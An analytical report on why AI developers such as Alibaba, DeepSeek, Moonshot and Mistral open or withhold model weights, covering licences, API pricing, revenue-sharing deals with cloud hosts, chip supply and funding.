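Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on November 16, 2026 without releasing its weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that smaller versions would follow soon. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model whose weights Alibaba had released.

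The simplest explanation for Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max is that it wanted to protect its own products, which fits the licences from August onwards. The price doesn't suggest that Alibaba closed the model to charge more for it, since Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens, down from $2 for Qwen3.8-Max. Safety isn't an obvious explanation either, because Alibaba withheld the weights even after removing training data meant to improve the model's hacking skills, much as Moonshot did before it published K3.1 Pro. Chinese officials have talked to Alibaba about overseas access to its models, so the decision may not have been purely commercial.

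By early December, Alibaba had released the weights of the first small Qwen4 model under the Apache 2.0 license. The model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, accepts text, images and video and can take in more than a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

Alibaba opened its best model once, in August 2026, and has otherwise kept its Max models closed, so it isn't quite right to say that it has moved from opening its best models to opening its second best. It regularly opens a good small model, which may be well below second best. Its best open model is now the reduced Qwen3.8-Max, a generation behind. Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 later, but Alibaba doesn't seem to have made the same promise for Qwen4-Max.

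Alibaba's decisions about releasing its flagship models have had little effect on the open frontier so far. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on the version of Artificial Analysis' index in use in August, but Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, scored 60. The case of Qwen4-Max is harder to judge. Alibaba said it beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, but Alibaba's own charts show it far behind on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 48.5 to 67.2, so it might not have taken the lead even with open weights.

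Publishing Qwen4-Max's weights could have made the open frontier less dependent on Moonshot. K3.1 Pro leads Tencent's Hy4 by 14 points on the Progress Index. If Qwen4-Max scored 6 points below K3.1 Pro, publishing it would leave the highest open-weight score unchanged, but the loss if Moonshot stopped releasing weights would shrink from 14 points to 6.

Alibaba matters most for its small models. In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, only 6 points below a flagship with almost ninety times as many weights, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* described it as easily the most capable model for a consumer machine. Alibaba can keep improving such models while its flagships stay closed, because it can distil them from the flagship internally, but outsiders lose the chance to distil their own from the full weights. If Alibaba stopped publishing small models too, people could switch to Meta's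 Muse Glimmer or Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which are about the same size, but they would probably lose some capability and many ready-made variants.

Alibaba has already stopped releasing the weights of its newer video models. It published Wan 2.1 and 2.2 under Apache 2.0, and people downloaded them more than 30 million times, but it offered versions 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 only as paid services. AI Central reports that over 100 developers backed a GitHub request to release the Wan 2.5 weights, without success. Popularity didn't keep the Wan series open, so Qwen's 3 billion downloads don't guarantee that its models will stay open. For now, Alibaba has a stronger reason to keep the small language models open, since they cost it few sales and keep programmers familiar with Qwen.

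## DeepSeek: permissive licences and research standing

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, has released the weights of each main language model it has launched since V3 in December 2024, usually with a technical report on how it built the model. It also sells access to these models through an API, so it gives competitors the same product it charges for. Alibaba has released the weights of a Max flagship only once. DeepSeek could put revenue second while a hedge fund funded it, but in 2026 it took on outside shareholders for the first time.

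### Releases and licences

| Date | Model | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | DeepSeek's own, with limits on use |
| January 2025 | R1 | MIT |
| March 2025 | V3-0324 (update) | MIT |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | MIT |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | MIT |
| April 2026 | V4 | MIT |
| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | MIT |
| October 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 (update) | MIT |

DeepSeek has a reputation for permissive terms, but it released only V3's code under the MIT licence. The licence for V3's weights prohibited military use, among other things. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, its first major reasoning model, under MIT and expressly allowed people to train other models on its outputs. Meta's Muse licence restricts such training. DeepSeek has used MIT for its main models ever since, including V4.1-Flash.

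V4.1-Flash is the smallest model of a new family, but it was the best DeepSeek offered when it came out. It has 552 billion weights, and uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. DeepSeek reported in its September 10 announcement that the model beat V4-Pro, the larger model from the previous generation (DeepSeek, 2026). Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, describes V4 as DeepSeek's first model with more than a trillion weights. On September 14 DeepSeek began sending all requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro is ready. In October it published the weights of an update to Flash, whereas Alibaba had kept its September update to Qwen3.8-Max closed.

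DeepSeek does not release its training data, but its reports disclose a lot. The V3 report describes the model's design and gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes salaries, research and failed experiments, though many headlines didn't mention this. Other developers have used these reports. For example, Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes a design similar to V3's. V4.1-Flash is well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the best open-weight models would be no less capable today if DeepSeek stopped publishing, but losing its reports could slow down the leading companies.

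### Liang Wenfeng's reasons

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in a July 2024 interview with Waves, a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, that closed weights give only brief protection when a technology changes this fast, and that even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He saw a team that has learned how to invent things as the lasting advantage. In his view, such a team loses little by publishing, and openness helps to recruit and keep researchers because they enjoy seeing others build on their work.

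Liang could act on this because High-Flyer, the hedge fund he co-founded, funded DeepSeek from its start in 2023 and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. He told Waves that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money and that its real problem was getting chips. A start-up that needed new investors every year would have found it harder to justify giving its product away.

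A transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors, dated May 20, 2026 and leaked in July, shows Liang making a similar case. The Chinese business site 虎嗅 published most of it in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026), warning that the text came from speech recognition and that DeepSeek hadn't confirmed it. 刘 (2026), in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, also obtained a transcript and got no reply from the company. The remarks are good evidence of what Liang told investors, but they aren't a public commitment.

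According to these accounts, Liang said DeepSeek's strongest models would probably stay open. 凤凰网财经's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) adds that he ruled out publishing a weaker model while keeping a stronger one, as Meta and Alibaba now do. He expected AI to grow to perhaps a tenth of the economy, too much for any company to keep for itself, and thought resistance would defeat any company that tried. He believed DeepSeek would do better to take a small share and raise its chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything a person can. His argument rests on a large claim about history that is hard to check. He was more concrete about staff, calling a stable team the one thing he couldn't give up and saying employees cheered when he cut a model's price by three quarters.

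### What R1 changed

DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. Within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors worried that good models might need fewer chips than they had thought. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 that September. Open weights, which let outsiders test DeepSeek's claims within days, were only part of the reason for this attention. R1 was also free to use and came from a company few people had heard of.

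DeepSeek's effect on Baidu, a Chinese rival, is well documented. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. In February 2025 Baidu promised to open its Ernie 4.5 models, and Li told investors that DeepSeek had taught the company how much openness helps adoption. Baidu published the weights on June 30. Tencent reacted differently, adding R1 to its own products within weeks.

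The evidence is weaker for Chinese start-ups. Webster argues that the attention DeepSeek received showed them that an open release could help attract investment and recruits. That is plausible, and several published stronger models later in 2025. But Alibaba's Qwen had already become popular through open weights, and a shortage of chips gave start-ups another reason to let others run their models. Without a statement like Li's, nobody can tell how many of these releases would have happened anyway.

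Liang thinks some of his competitors would rather not publish. In the transcript, he said that openness felt forced at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), whereas DeepSeek had intended it from the start. A rival's opinion is poor evidence of Z.ai's motives. But if Liang is right, closing DeepSeek's models would affect more than its own ranking, because it would reduce the pressure on other developers to release theirs openly.

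### Why hosting companies haven't undercut it

Any hosting company can download V4.1-Flash and compete with DeepSeek's API. Liang told investors this didn't worry him, because few companies could run the models as cheaply. He said small firms lack the resources and large ones find it hard to organise the work.

He also said DeepSeek sets its prices so that a new batch of servers should earn back its cost in about ten months. He presented this as restraint, but it leaves plenty of profit. DeepSeek spreads the cost of a server over three to five years in its accounts. At that rate, a server brings in 3.6 times its cost in three years, so hardware takes up only 28% of revenue, before electricity and staff.

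Liang guessed that the costs of Alibaba or Tencent would be several times higher than DeepSeek's. Ignoring electricity and staff again:

host's payback in months = 10 × (host's hardware cost per token ÷ DeepSeek's) ÷ (new price ÷ current price)

A host with four times DeepSeek's costs would need 40 months to earn back the cost of its servers at DeepSeek's current price, longer than many companies would keep them. If DeepSeek doubled its price, the same host would need only 20 months and could profitably enter the market. Open weights therefore limit how much DeepSeek can charge. Liang said in the transcript that customers would use nearly as many tokens at twice the price, so revenue would almost double. That would hold only if no host undercut DeepSeek.

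Much of the cost advantage comes from caching. An AI agent sends the same instructions and files again with every step, and a host that has saved its earlier calculations can skip most of the work. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives DeepSeek's off-peak prices as $0.003 per million tokens for saved input and $0.15 for new input. In live traffic on Huawei chips, 97.2% of input was already saved, according to 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). The average price of input at that rate is:

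0.972 × $0.003 + 0.028 × $0.15 ≈ $0.007 per million tokens

A host that saved nothing and charged $0.15 throughout would be about 21 times as expensive. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, but a gap that large suggests the software for running a model can matter as much as the weights.

### The production code and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek has started to publish that software too. On October 20, 2026, it released DeepInfer, which it uses to run its models for customers and which works with Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026)). On December 1, it added the production code for Huawei's Ascend chips, which already handle a large amount of V4.1-Flash's traffic.

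Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese think tank CCID, told 科技日报 that DeepSeek hadn't fully released several parts that a complete service needs, including the distributed cache and the software that balances work between copies of a model. Other companies therefore get most of the benefit of DeepSeek's work on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek keeps some of what makes its own service cheap. If low running costs protect its API business, this limits the damage from the release. It is unclear whether DeepSeek left these parts out on purpose or just hasn't finished cleaning up the code.

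DeepSeek said it wanted to help more teams use Chinese chips, and it published figures to show that the chips could make money. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (连, 2026) reports that each Ascend card brought in revenue of 118 yuan (about $18) an hour at off-peak prices, on requests averaging 98,000 tokens of input. At that rate, a card running around the clock would bring in roughly 860,000 yuan in ten months. By Liang's rule, DeepSeek could pay up to about that much for each card and its share of the other equipment.

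This depends on open weights. If V4.1-Flash were closed, only DeepSeek and its partners would buy Ascend cards to run it, and the code would be little use to anyone else. Because the weights are free, any Chinese cloud company can copy a setup that works. Programmers have long tuned their software mainly for Nvidia, and Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, describes the time Ascend users had to spend adapting it themselves. DeepSeek has now done some of that work for them.

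However, more demand doesn't necessarily mean more sales. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said in the same investor meeting that the bottleneck for Chinese chips was now production capacity rather than software. As long as Huawei sells every card it can make, new customers mostly push up the price or lengthen the queue. Share prices are weak evidence too. Chu reports that shares in two companies linked to Huawei rose by the exchange's daily limit on December 2, but it was their fifth such day in a row, so most of the rise came before DeepSeek's announcement.

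Unlike Nvidia, which sells chips, DeepSeek buys them, so it gains when they get cheaper. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) quotes Liang as hoping to buy chips at a reasonable price so that he won't have to make his own. Software that runs on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware gives him a choice of suppliers. In the short run, DeepSeek may be tightening its own supply by recruiting other buyers for scarce Ascend cards. The strategy makes more sense over several years, if Huawei responds to steady orders by building more capacity and other users help improve the code.

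### Outside shareholders

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.7 billion) in its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026. Liang put in about 20 billion of this, Tencent about 10 billion, companies linked to the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, and a state AI fund just under 1 billion. At the reported valuation of 325 to 351 billion yuan, the outside investors together bought less than a tenth of the company.

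Liang chose his investors carefully. One investor who took part in the talks told 刘 that DeepSeek had attached many restrictions. That investor declined to invest because it wasn't clear how the company would make money or how shareholders could eventually sell their shares. Investors who wanted quick returns were therefore likely to stay out. Tencent, the largest outside investor, may even prefer open weights, since it offers V4.1-Flash in its own coding and office tools and the MIT licence lets it run the model without paying a fee.

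DeepSeek has reportedly raised another $15 billion in a second round. Zhang's (2026) headline on October 22 was *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL*. The next day, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the round was complete. A valuation of 500 billion yuan circulated in September. If the company was worth that much before the new money, and outside investors supplied all of it, they would now hold about a quarter of the company. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, cites reports that DeepSeek might apply for a Shanghai listing by the end of 2026 and sell shares to the public in 2027. The company hadn't commented on those reports.

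A listing would probably change more than the private rounds have, because Liang can turn away an impatient fund but can't choose who buys shares on an exchange. Employees now hold options too, so those who once cheered a price cut would see how it affected their savings. DeepSeek's spending may also grow. Liang told investors that $1 billion a year in revenue would cover all its costs, including research, but he plans to build large computing clusters, and a company that raises $15 billion presumably expects to spend far more.

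If shareholders wanted higher profits, DeepSeek could charge somewhat more for its API and keep publishing, as long as hosts couldn't profitably undercut it. To charge a lot more, it would have to close its next model or adopt a revenue-threshold licence like those of its rivals. It also has a product to protect now. DeepSeek Harness, its tool for AI agents, had 1.54 million daily users in November, according to a headline on the site of 第一财经 (2026). Alibaba's licences became stricter when it had similar products to protect.

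So far, DeepSeek's actions show no sign of this pressure. Three months after the first round closed, it cut the price of cached input by 60% and released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that DeepSeek has also completed registration to publish models abroad under China's new export rules.

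V4.1-Pro will be a better test, because it should be the first flagship that DeepSeek launches with outside shareholders. DeepSeek mentioned the model in its September announcement but didn't promise to release the weights. 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro灰测能力暴涨* (2026) reported in November that some users already had access. A developer who requested V4-Pro got a model that solved 32 of 50 tasks, up from 24 for the August version. But DeepSeek had been sending V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, so the developer may have tested Flash. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have launched V4.1-Pro by early December. It will probably publish the weights, given its record and what Liang told investors, though that is less certain if the model is good enough to take the lead from Moonshot.

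## Moonshot: Kimi K3 and revenue sharing

Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, sells access to its flagship models and publishes their weights, as DeepSeek does. DeepSeek lets any hosting company run its models for free. Moonshot did too until July 2026, when it published Kimi K3 under a licence that requires nearly every hosting company to negotiate with it before running the model. It then asked the largest ones for up to 30% of what they earn from the model.

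According to the blog Interconnected, Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, and the response was so poor that it decided to publish the weights of later models. Publishing the weights brought Moonshot users, but not necessarily money. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor had used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that Thinking Machines had used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling.

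### The July release

Moonshot announced K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on July 16, 2026, and began selling access through its own apps and API. Nobody else could run the model yet. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that day that Moonshot would release the weights on July 27.

On July 19 Moonshot stopped accepting new retail subscribers. Requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and nearly filled its computing clusters, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). Moonshot reserved its chips for existing subscribers and said it would reopen gradually as it added capacity. It published the weights on July 27, as promised.

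Moonshot had promised the weights three days before it paused subscriptions, so the surge can't have caused the release. But it already knew it was short of chips. On July 3 its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, said hardware was scarce worldwide and that Moonshot limited how many tokens customers could use per minute, favouring some sales channels over others (智东西's *对话Kimi B端负责人黄震昕* (2026)). American export controls contributed to the shortage. The shortage is a plausible reason for publishing K3, though Moonshot had been publishing weights for a year and might have released K3 anyway.

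### Using other companies' chips

While Moonshot keeps a model's weights private, its sales are limited by what its own and rented chips can process. Once it publishes the weights, hosting companies can serve the remaining demand. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that this lets the developer use computing capacity that others have already paid for.

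Some companies that sell Kimi add no computing capacity. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* distinguishes hosts, which run the model themselves, from resellers, which only forward requests to a company that runs it. Amazon has done both. It resells Moonshot's own API on AWS Marketplace, so Moonshot still has to supply the chips. On Bedrock, Amazon runs Kimi models on its own computers. Together AI and DigitalOcean run K3 on their own infrastructure, and by the end of August more than ten companies offered the model.

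K3 suits this arrangement because few customers can run it themselves. 字母榜's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026) reports that the download is 1.56 terabytes and that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together. According to TechNode, Moonshot's next flagship, K3.1 Pro, can also run on Huawei's Ascend chips, so Chinese hosts that can't get Nvidia's best chips may be able to offer it.

However, hosts couldn't directly fix the problem Moonshot had in July, when it had paused subscriptions to its own consumer service. Hosts mostly sell API access to programmers and businesses, so they could help only by taking over API work, which would free some of Moonshot's chips for subscribers. It is unclear how much API work they took over.

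### The K3 licence

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, with an added condition that very large products display the model's name (quoted in Willison, 2026). The K3 licence keeps that rule for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, and adds another rule for companies that sell access to models.

The Kimi K3 licence, on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, defines "Model as a Service" as any service that lets customers run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If a company offers such a service, and it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

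The $20 million threshold counts all of the group's revenue, however little comes from K3. A telecoms company with sales of $5 billion would need an agreement to sell even a few thousand dollars' worth of K3 access, while a start-up with total sales of $5 million could host the model for free. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that sells access to models exceeds it.

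Four kinds of use need no agreement:

- running K3 internally, without offering it or its outputs to anyone else
- building it into specific features of a product for end users, if the company doesn't also sell model access
- passing requests on to another company that hosts it
- using it through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner"

A company that makes a coding assistant with K3 owes Moonshot nothing unless it also sells model access, whereas Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max covers large sellers of such assistants. The K3 licence also has no clause against training other models on K3's outputs, while Meta restricts such training on the outputs of Muse Spark Open. The K3 licence doesn't set a price for hosting or give Moonshot a right to inspect a host's records, so Moonshot and the host have to settle both in a separate agreement.

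Anyone can still download K3, keep it and run it privately, although one commenter on Hugging Face argued that these terms make it "a licensable model" and not an open-weight one. Those freedoms would disappear if Moonshot stopped publishing weights.

### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Reuters reported on August 7 that Moonshot planned to ask large commercial users for up to 30% of their K3 revenue. On August 26, citing three people familiar with the talks, it reported that Moonshot was discussing such terms with Microsoft, Amazon and Google (The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*). The talks were at an early stage, and the two sides hadn't agreed on how to divide the revenue, what data Moonshot could see or how to audit the number of tokens sold.

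The same sources said Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, but gave no names or rates. The only smaller deal on public record is with Chinasoft, a Chinese IT services company, which announced on July 20 that it would share revenue from Kimi tokens with Moonshot. Moonshot provides the model, while Chinasoft finds and serves customers in industries such as energy and finance. Chinasoft may therefore be paying mainly for a service that Moonshot runs, so the deal is weak evidence that hosts will pay for weights they can download.

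Amazon's talks ended in a deal, and K3 became available on Bedrock on September 21. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, reported that revenue sharing had taken effect and that Alibaba Cloud had a similar arrangement. Neither that report nor TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* gives a percentage. Amazon already offered the older Kimi K2.5 on Bedrock, and the licences of the time didn't require a host to share revenue, so Moonshot gained something new from the negotiation.

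Of the world's three largest clouds, only Amazon had listed K3. Moonshot was still negotiating with other overseas clouds, and there doesn't seem to be a reported agreement with Microsoft or Google. TMTPost therefore overstated the deal by calling it the first revenue-sharing arrangement between a Chinese model developer and all three.

Microsoft may not need its own agreement with Moonshot to offer K3. Its Azure customers have been able to use the model since July 30 through the hosting company Fireworks AI (TechNode, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026). Fireworks is one of Moonshot's partners, and the licence exempts companies that only pass requests on to another host. If Microsoft's arrangement qualifies, it can leave dealings with Moonshot to Fireworks.

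### What a 30% share would leave the host

*杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (China News Weekly, 2026) points out that a 30% share could mean very different sums. Suppose a customer spends $100 on K3 and the host spends $60 on computing. Moonshot could take 30% of the full $100 (gross revenue) or 30% of the $40 left after computing costs. The table shows both cases, and what happens if the host gives the customer a 20% discount.

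| Customer pays | Moonshot's share | Moonshot gets | Host keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30% of gross revenue | $30 | $10 |
| $100 | 30% after computing cost | $12 | $28 |
| $80 | 30% of gross revenue | $24 | −$4 |
| $80 | 30% after computing cost | $6 | $14 |

At the full price, 30% of gross revenue is three quarters of the host's margin. It also limits how far the host can cut its price:

lowest price without a loss = computing cost ÷ (1 − share of gross revenue) = $60 ÷ 0.7 ≈ $86

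If Moonshot took its share after costs, the host could charge as little as $60 without losing money. A share of gross revenue would therefore protect Moonshot's own API from cheap competition. If Moonshot's computing also costs $60, it could profitably charge $85, a price that no host paying that share could match without losing money.

腾讯科技 found that Together and Modal charged about the same for K3 as Moonshot's $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and that DigitalOcean charged slightly less. A gross revenue share would help explain why the prices were close, but so would a shortage of chips, because hosts that can sell all their capacity at Moonshot's price have no reason to charge less. 腾讯科技 found no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price.

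Moonshot can also reduce hosts' margins by cutting its own price. It priced K3.1 Pro a third below K3, at $2 and $10 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). If the same terms apply and the model costs as much to run as K3, a host that matched the cut would receive about $67 for the $100 job, pay Moonshot $20 and lose $13. But Artificial Analysis lists 18 offers for K3.1 Pro, so probably either hosts' costs are lower than in this example or Moonshot takes less than 30% of gross revenue.

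Guo Tao, an investor quoted by China News Weekly, thought 30% was Moonshot's opening position and would be very hard to get from the big cloud providers. He is probably right if the share applies to gross revenue, but 30% looks affordable if computing costs are deducted first.

### Measuring use and collecting the money

Moonshot can easily find companies that host K3, because they have to advertise for customers. Checking how much they sell is harder. Together charges mostly by the token, so its revenue from K3 is fairly clear. Amazon and Microsoft sell large customers annual contracts that combine many products, with discounts and reserved capacity. If K3 is one of fifty services in a $30 million contract, Moonshot and the host can argue at length about how much of that revenue to attribute to K3.

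吕 reports that the clouds' payments depend on how much customers use the model. A fixed fee per token would avoid the argument about contracts, but it would make discounts more expensive for the host. In the $80 example, the host would lose $10 if the fee were $30. Moonshot would also need usage records, while the clouds have to protect their customers' data. An outside auditor could probably solve this by counting tokens without reading anyone's text.

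Moonshot will lose more revenue to uses that its licence allows. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* reproduces a guide to running the model on servers rented from Amazon. A bank that follows the guide for internal work pays Amazon for the chips, and neither company owes Moonshot anything. Only a big organisation would rent 64 accelerators for this, but big organisations would otherwise spend the most on an API.

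If a host refuses to sign, Moonshot could sue, though the outcome is uncertain because courts have rarely considered such licences. Moonshot can also withhold help. Modal, for example, worked with Moonshot to have K3 ready on the day the weights came out, while a host without an agreement would have to start later and solve the technical problems alone. Agreements also carry a risk for Moonshot. US officials have accused it of copying an Anthropic model, and Interconnected argues that Washington could prohibit a signed contract more easily than a free download.

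### Rivals that charge hosts nothing

The fee Moonshot can charge also depends on how easily hosts can replace K3. DeepSeek publishes its models under the MIT license, and Tencent released a preview of Hy4 under Apache 2.0, so a host can sell either without sharing revenue. Suppose a host spends $60 on computing to produce $100 of K3 sales, and could earn a $20 profit by running one of these other models on the same chips. The host should switch if Moonshot takes 30% of gross revenue, which leaves it $10, but not if Moonshot takes 30% of what remains after computing costs, which leaves it $28.

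Some Chinese commentators think Moonshot is in a stronger position than this. Liu Gang, an economist quoted in Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), said the cloud companies' willingness to negotiate proved K3's irreplaceable value. Their willingness shows only that they thought a deal might be worthwhile. Amazon offers DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude on the same platform, and has since added its own open-weight model, Ergo.

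Moonshot's lead has grown since the talks, though. In August, K3 was only 2 points ahead of Qwen3.8-Max on Artificial Analysis' index, and Alibaba also wanted money from large hosts. K3.1 Pro is now 14 points ahead of Hy4 on the Progress Index. Hosts whose customers want the best open-weight model now have no close substitute, so Moonshot can ask for more, but that could change quickly. 腾讯科技 pointed out in August that Moonshot would lose bargaining power if another open model reached similar performance a few months later, with lower running costs and a looser licence. A revenue share is therefore most valuable to a developer that keeps releasing the leading model.

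### Whether revenue sharing keeps Kimi open

The licence for K3 is more restrictive than the one for K2, but it also gives Moonshot a better reason to publish. If Moonshot's computing costs are the same as a host's, it makes $40 on each $100 it sells through its own API. When its chips are fully used, it loses nothing if a customer moves to a host, because another customer will take their place, and whatever the host pays Moonshot is extra income.

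Once Moonshot has enough chips, it does lose money when a customer moves. It gives up $40 and receives $30 or $12 from the host. Publishing then pays only if hosts also bring in enough customers whom Moonshot couldn't have reached, such as companies that won't send data to a Chinese firm:

share of hosts' sales that must come from new customers = 1 − (Moonshot's fee ÷ its own margin)

If Moonshot receives 30% of gross revenue, the break-even share is 1 − 30/40, or 25%. If it receives 30% of revenue after costs, the share is 1 − 12/40, or 70%. Without any fee, the share is 100%, so losing even one customer would make publishing a net loss unless it helped Moonshot in some other way. These figures leave out companies that run K3 internally for free, as well as the recruits, reputation and later sales that openness may bring. Still, they suggest that revenue sharing can make openness pay for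 itself during a shortage. After the shortage, whether it does depends heavily on whether Moonshot's 30% is calculated before or after costs.

Revenue sharing could matter a great deal to Moonshot. If hosts sold $1 billion of Kimi a year and paid Moonshot 30%, it would receive $300 million without buying any chips. That equals its annualised revenue in mid-June, as reported by LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*.

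Moonshot needs such income because it wants to sell shares to the public. It filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in early September, while raising money privately at a valuation of $50 billion, or about 170 times June's annualised revenue. Sales had grown since June, but investors paying that price must expect them to grow much further. Z.ai, which is already listed, reported annualised revenue of $1.6 billion in August. Revenue sharing lets Moonshot tell investors that it earns money from other companies' sales as well as its own, and it would lose that income if it closed its models.

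The listing could also weaken the case for openness. Moonshot hoped to raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), and it needs more computing power for its next models and customers. If it can buy enough chips, it will no longer depend on hosts to reach customers it can't serve itself, and shareholders may ask why it accepts $12 or $30 on a sale that could earn it $40. Export controls make it less likely that Moonshot can buy enough chips soon, even with the money.

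So far Moonshot has kept releasing its models' weights. It launched K3.1 Pro on October 23 and released the weights on November 4, twelve days later, compared with eleven days for K3. In July the hosting company Together agreed to carry Moonshot's future open-weight models. Moonshot could make hosts wait longer for the weights, which would earn it more from each model without closing it. A delay of two or three months would let it keep all the API revenue while the model is newest, and would set back the open frontier by about as long, unless another developer had caught up.

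## Start-ups that switch between open and closed releases

Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, but few people took an interest in it, and the company released the weights of later models. Other start-ups began open, closed their best models and then opened them again. One explanation for such changes is that a start-up's incentives shift as it gains customers. An unknown company gives away weights to attract attention, recruits and its first customers. Once it has customers, free copies of its models compete with its own API, so it keeps the next model closed.

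Suppose a start-up has N customers who all pay about the same. Publishing its next model would attract a new customers, but a fraction f of all its customers would leave for free copies. Publishing then pays if:

(N + a) × (1 − f) > N, which means a > N × f ÷ (1 − f)

If f is 30%, a company with 100 customers needs 43 new ones to come out ahead, and a company with 10,000 needs almost 4,300. A burst of attention can easily bring in 43 customers.

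A stricter licence changes the sum because it keeps some hosting companies from offering cheap copies. If it lowers f to 10%, the larger company needs only about 1,100 new customers. Competition matters too. When other developers give away models that are about as good, a closed model also loses customers. If a fraction g would leave anyway, publishing pays when:

(N + a) × (1 − f) > N × (1 − g)

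Once g is as large as f, gaining even one new customer makes publishing worthwhile. By this reasoning, a start-up should close its models while they are clearly better than the free ones and reopen them when the free ones catch up, whatever its age or size.

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, after working at Google DeepMind and Meta. The company raised €105 million that June, according to Orrick (2026), its law firm.

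| Date | Model | Access | Company's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | open, Apache 2.0 | about €0.25 billion |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | open, Apache 2.0 | about €2 billion |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | closed | about €2 billion |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | open for research, paid licence for business | €5.8 billion |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | closed | €5.8 billion |
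| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | open, Apache 2.0 | €11.7 billion |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | open, custom licence | over €21 billion |

The first three rows fit the life cycle well. Mistral became known for two free models and was selling a closed one within three months of releasing the second. *Mistral Large* describes the closed model as second only to GPT-4 among those available through an API at launch. Mensch, the chief executive, said commercial models would pay for the company's research.

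The later rows don't fit this pattern. Mistral published Large 3 under one of the most permissive licences, when its valuation was nearly six times what it had been when it released its first flagship as a closed model. By then, customers could get better models for free, so a closed Large 3 would have been hard to sell. Mistral itself reported that Large 3 entered LMArena's ranking in sixth place among open models. In 2026 Mistral opened its middle tier as well, with a 128-billion-weight model described in *Mistral Releases 128-Billion Parameter Open-Weight Model on Hugging Face*.

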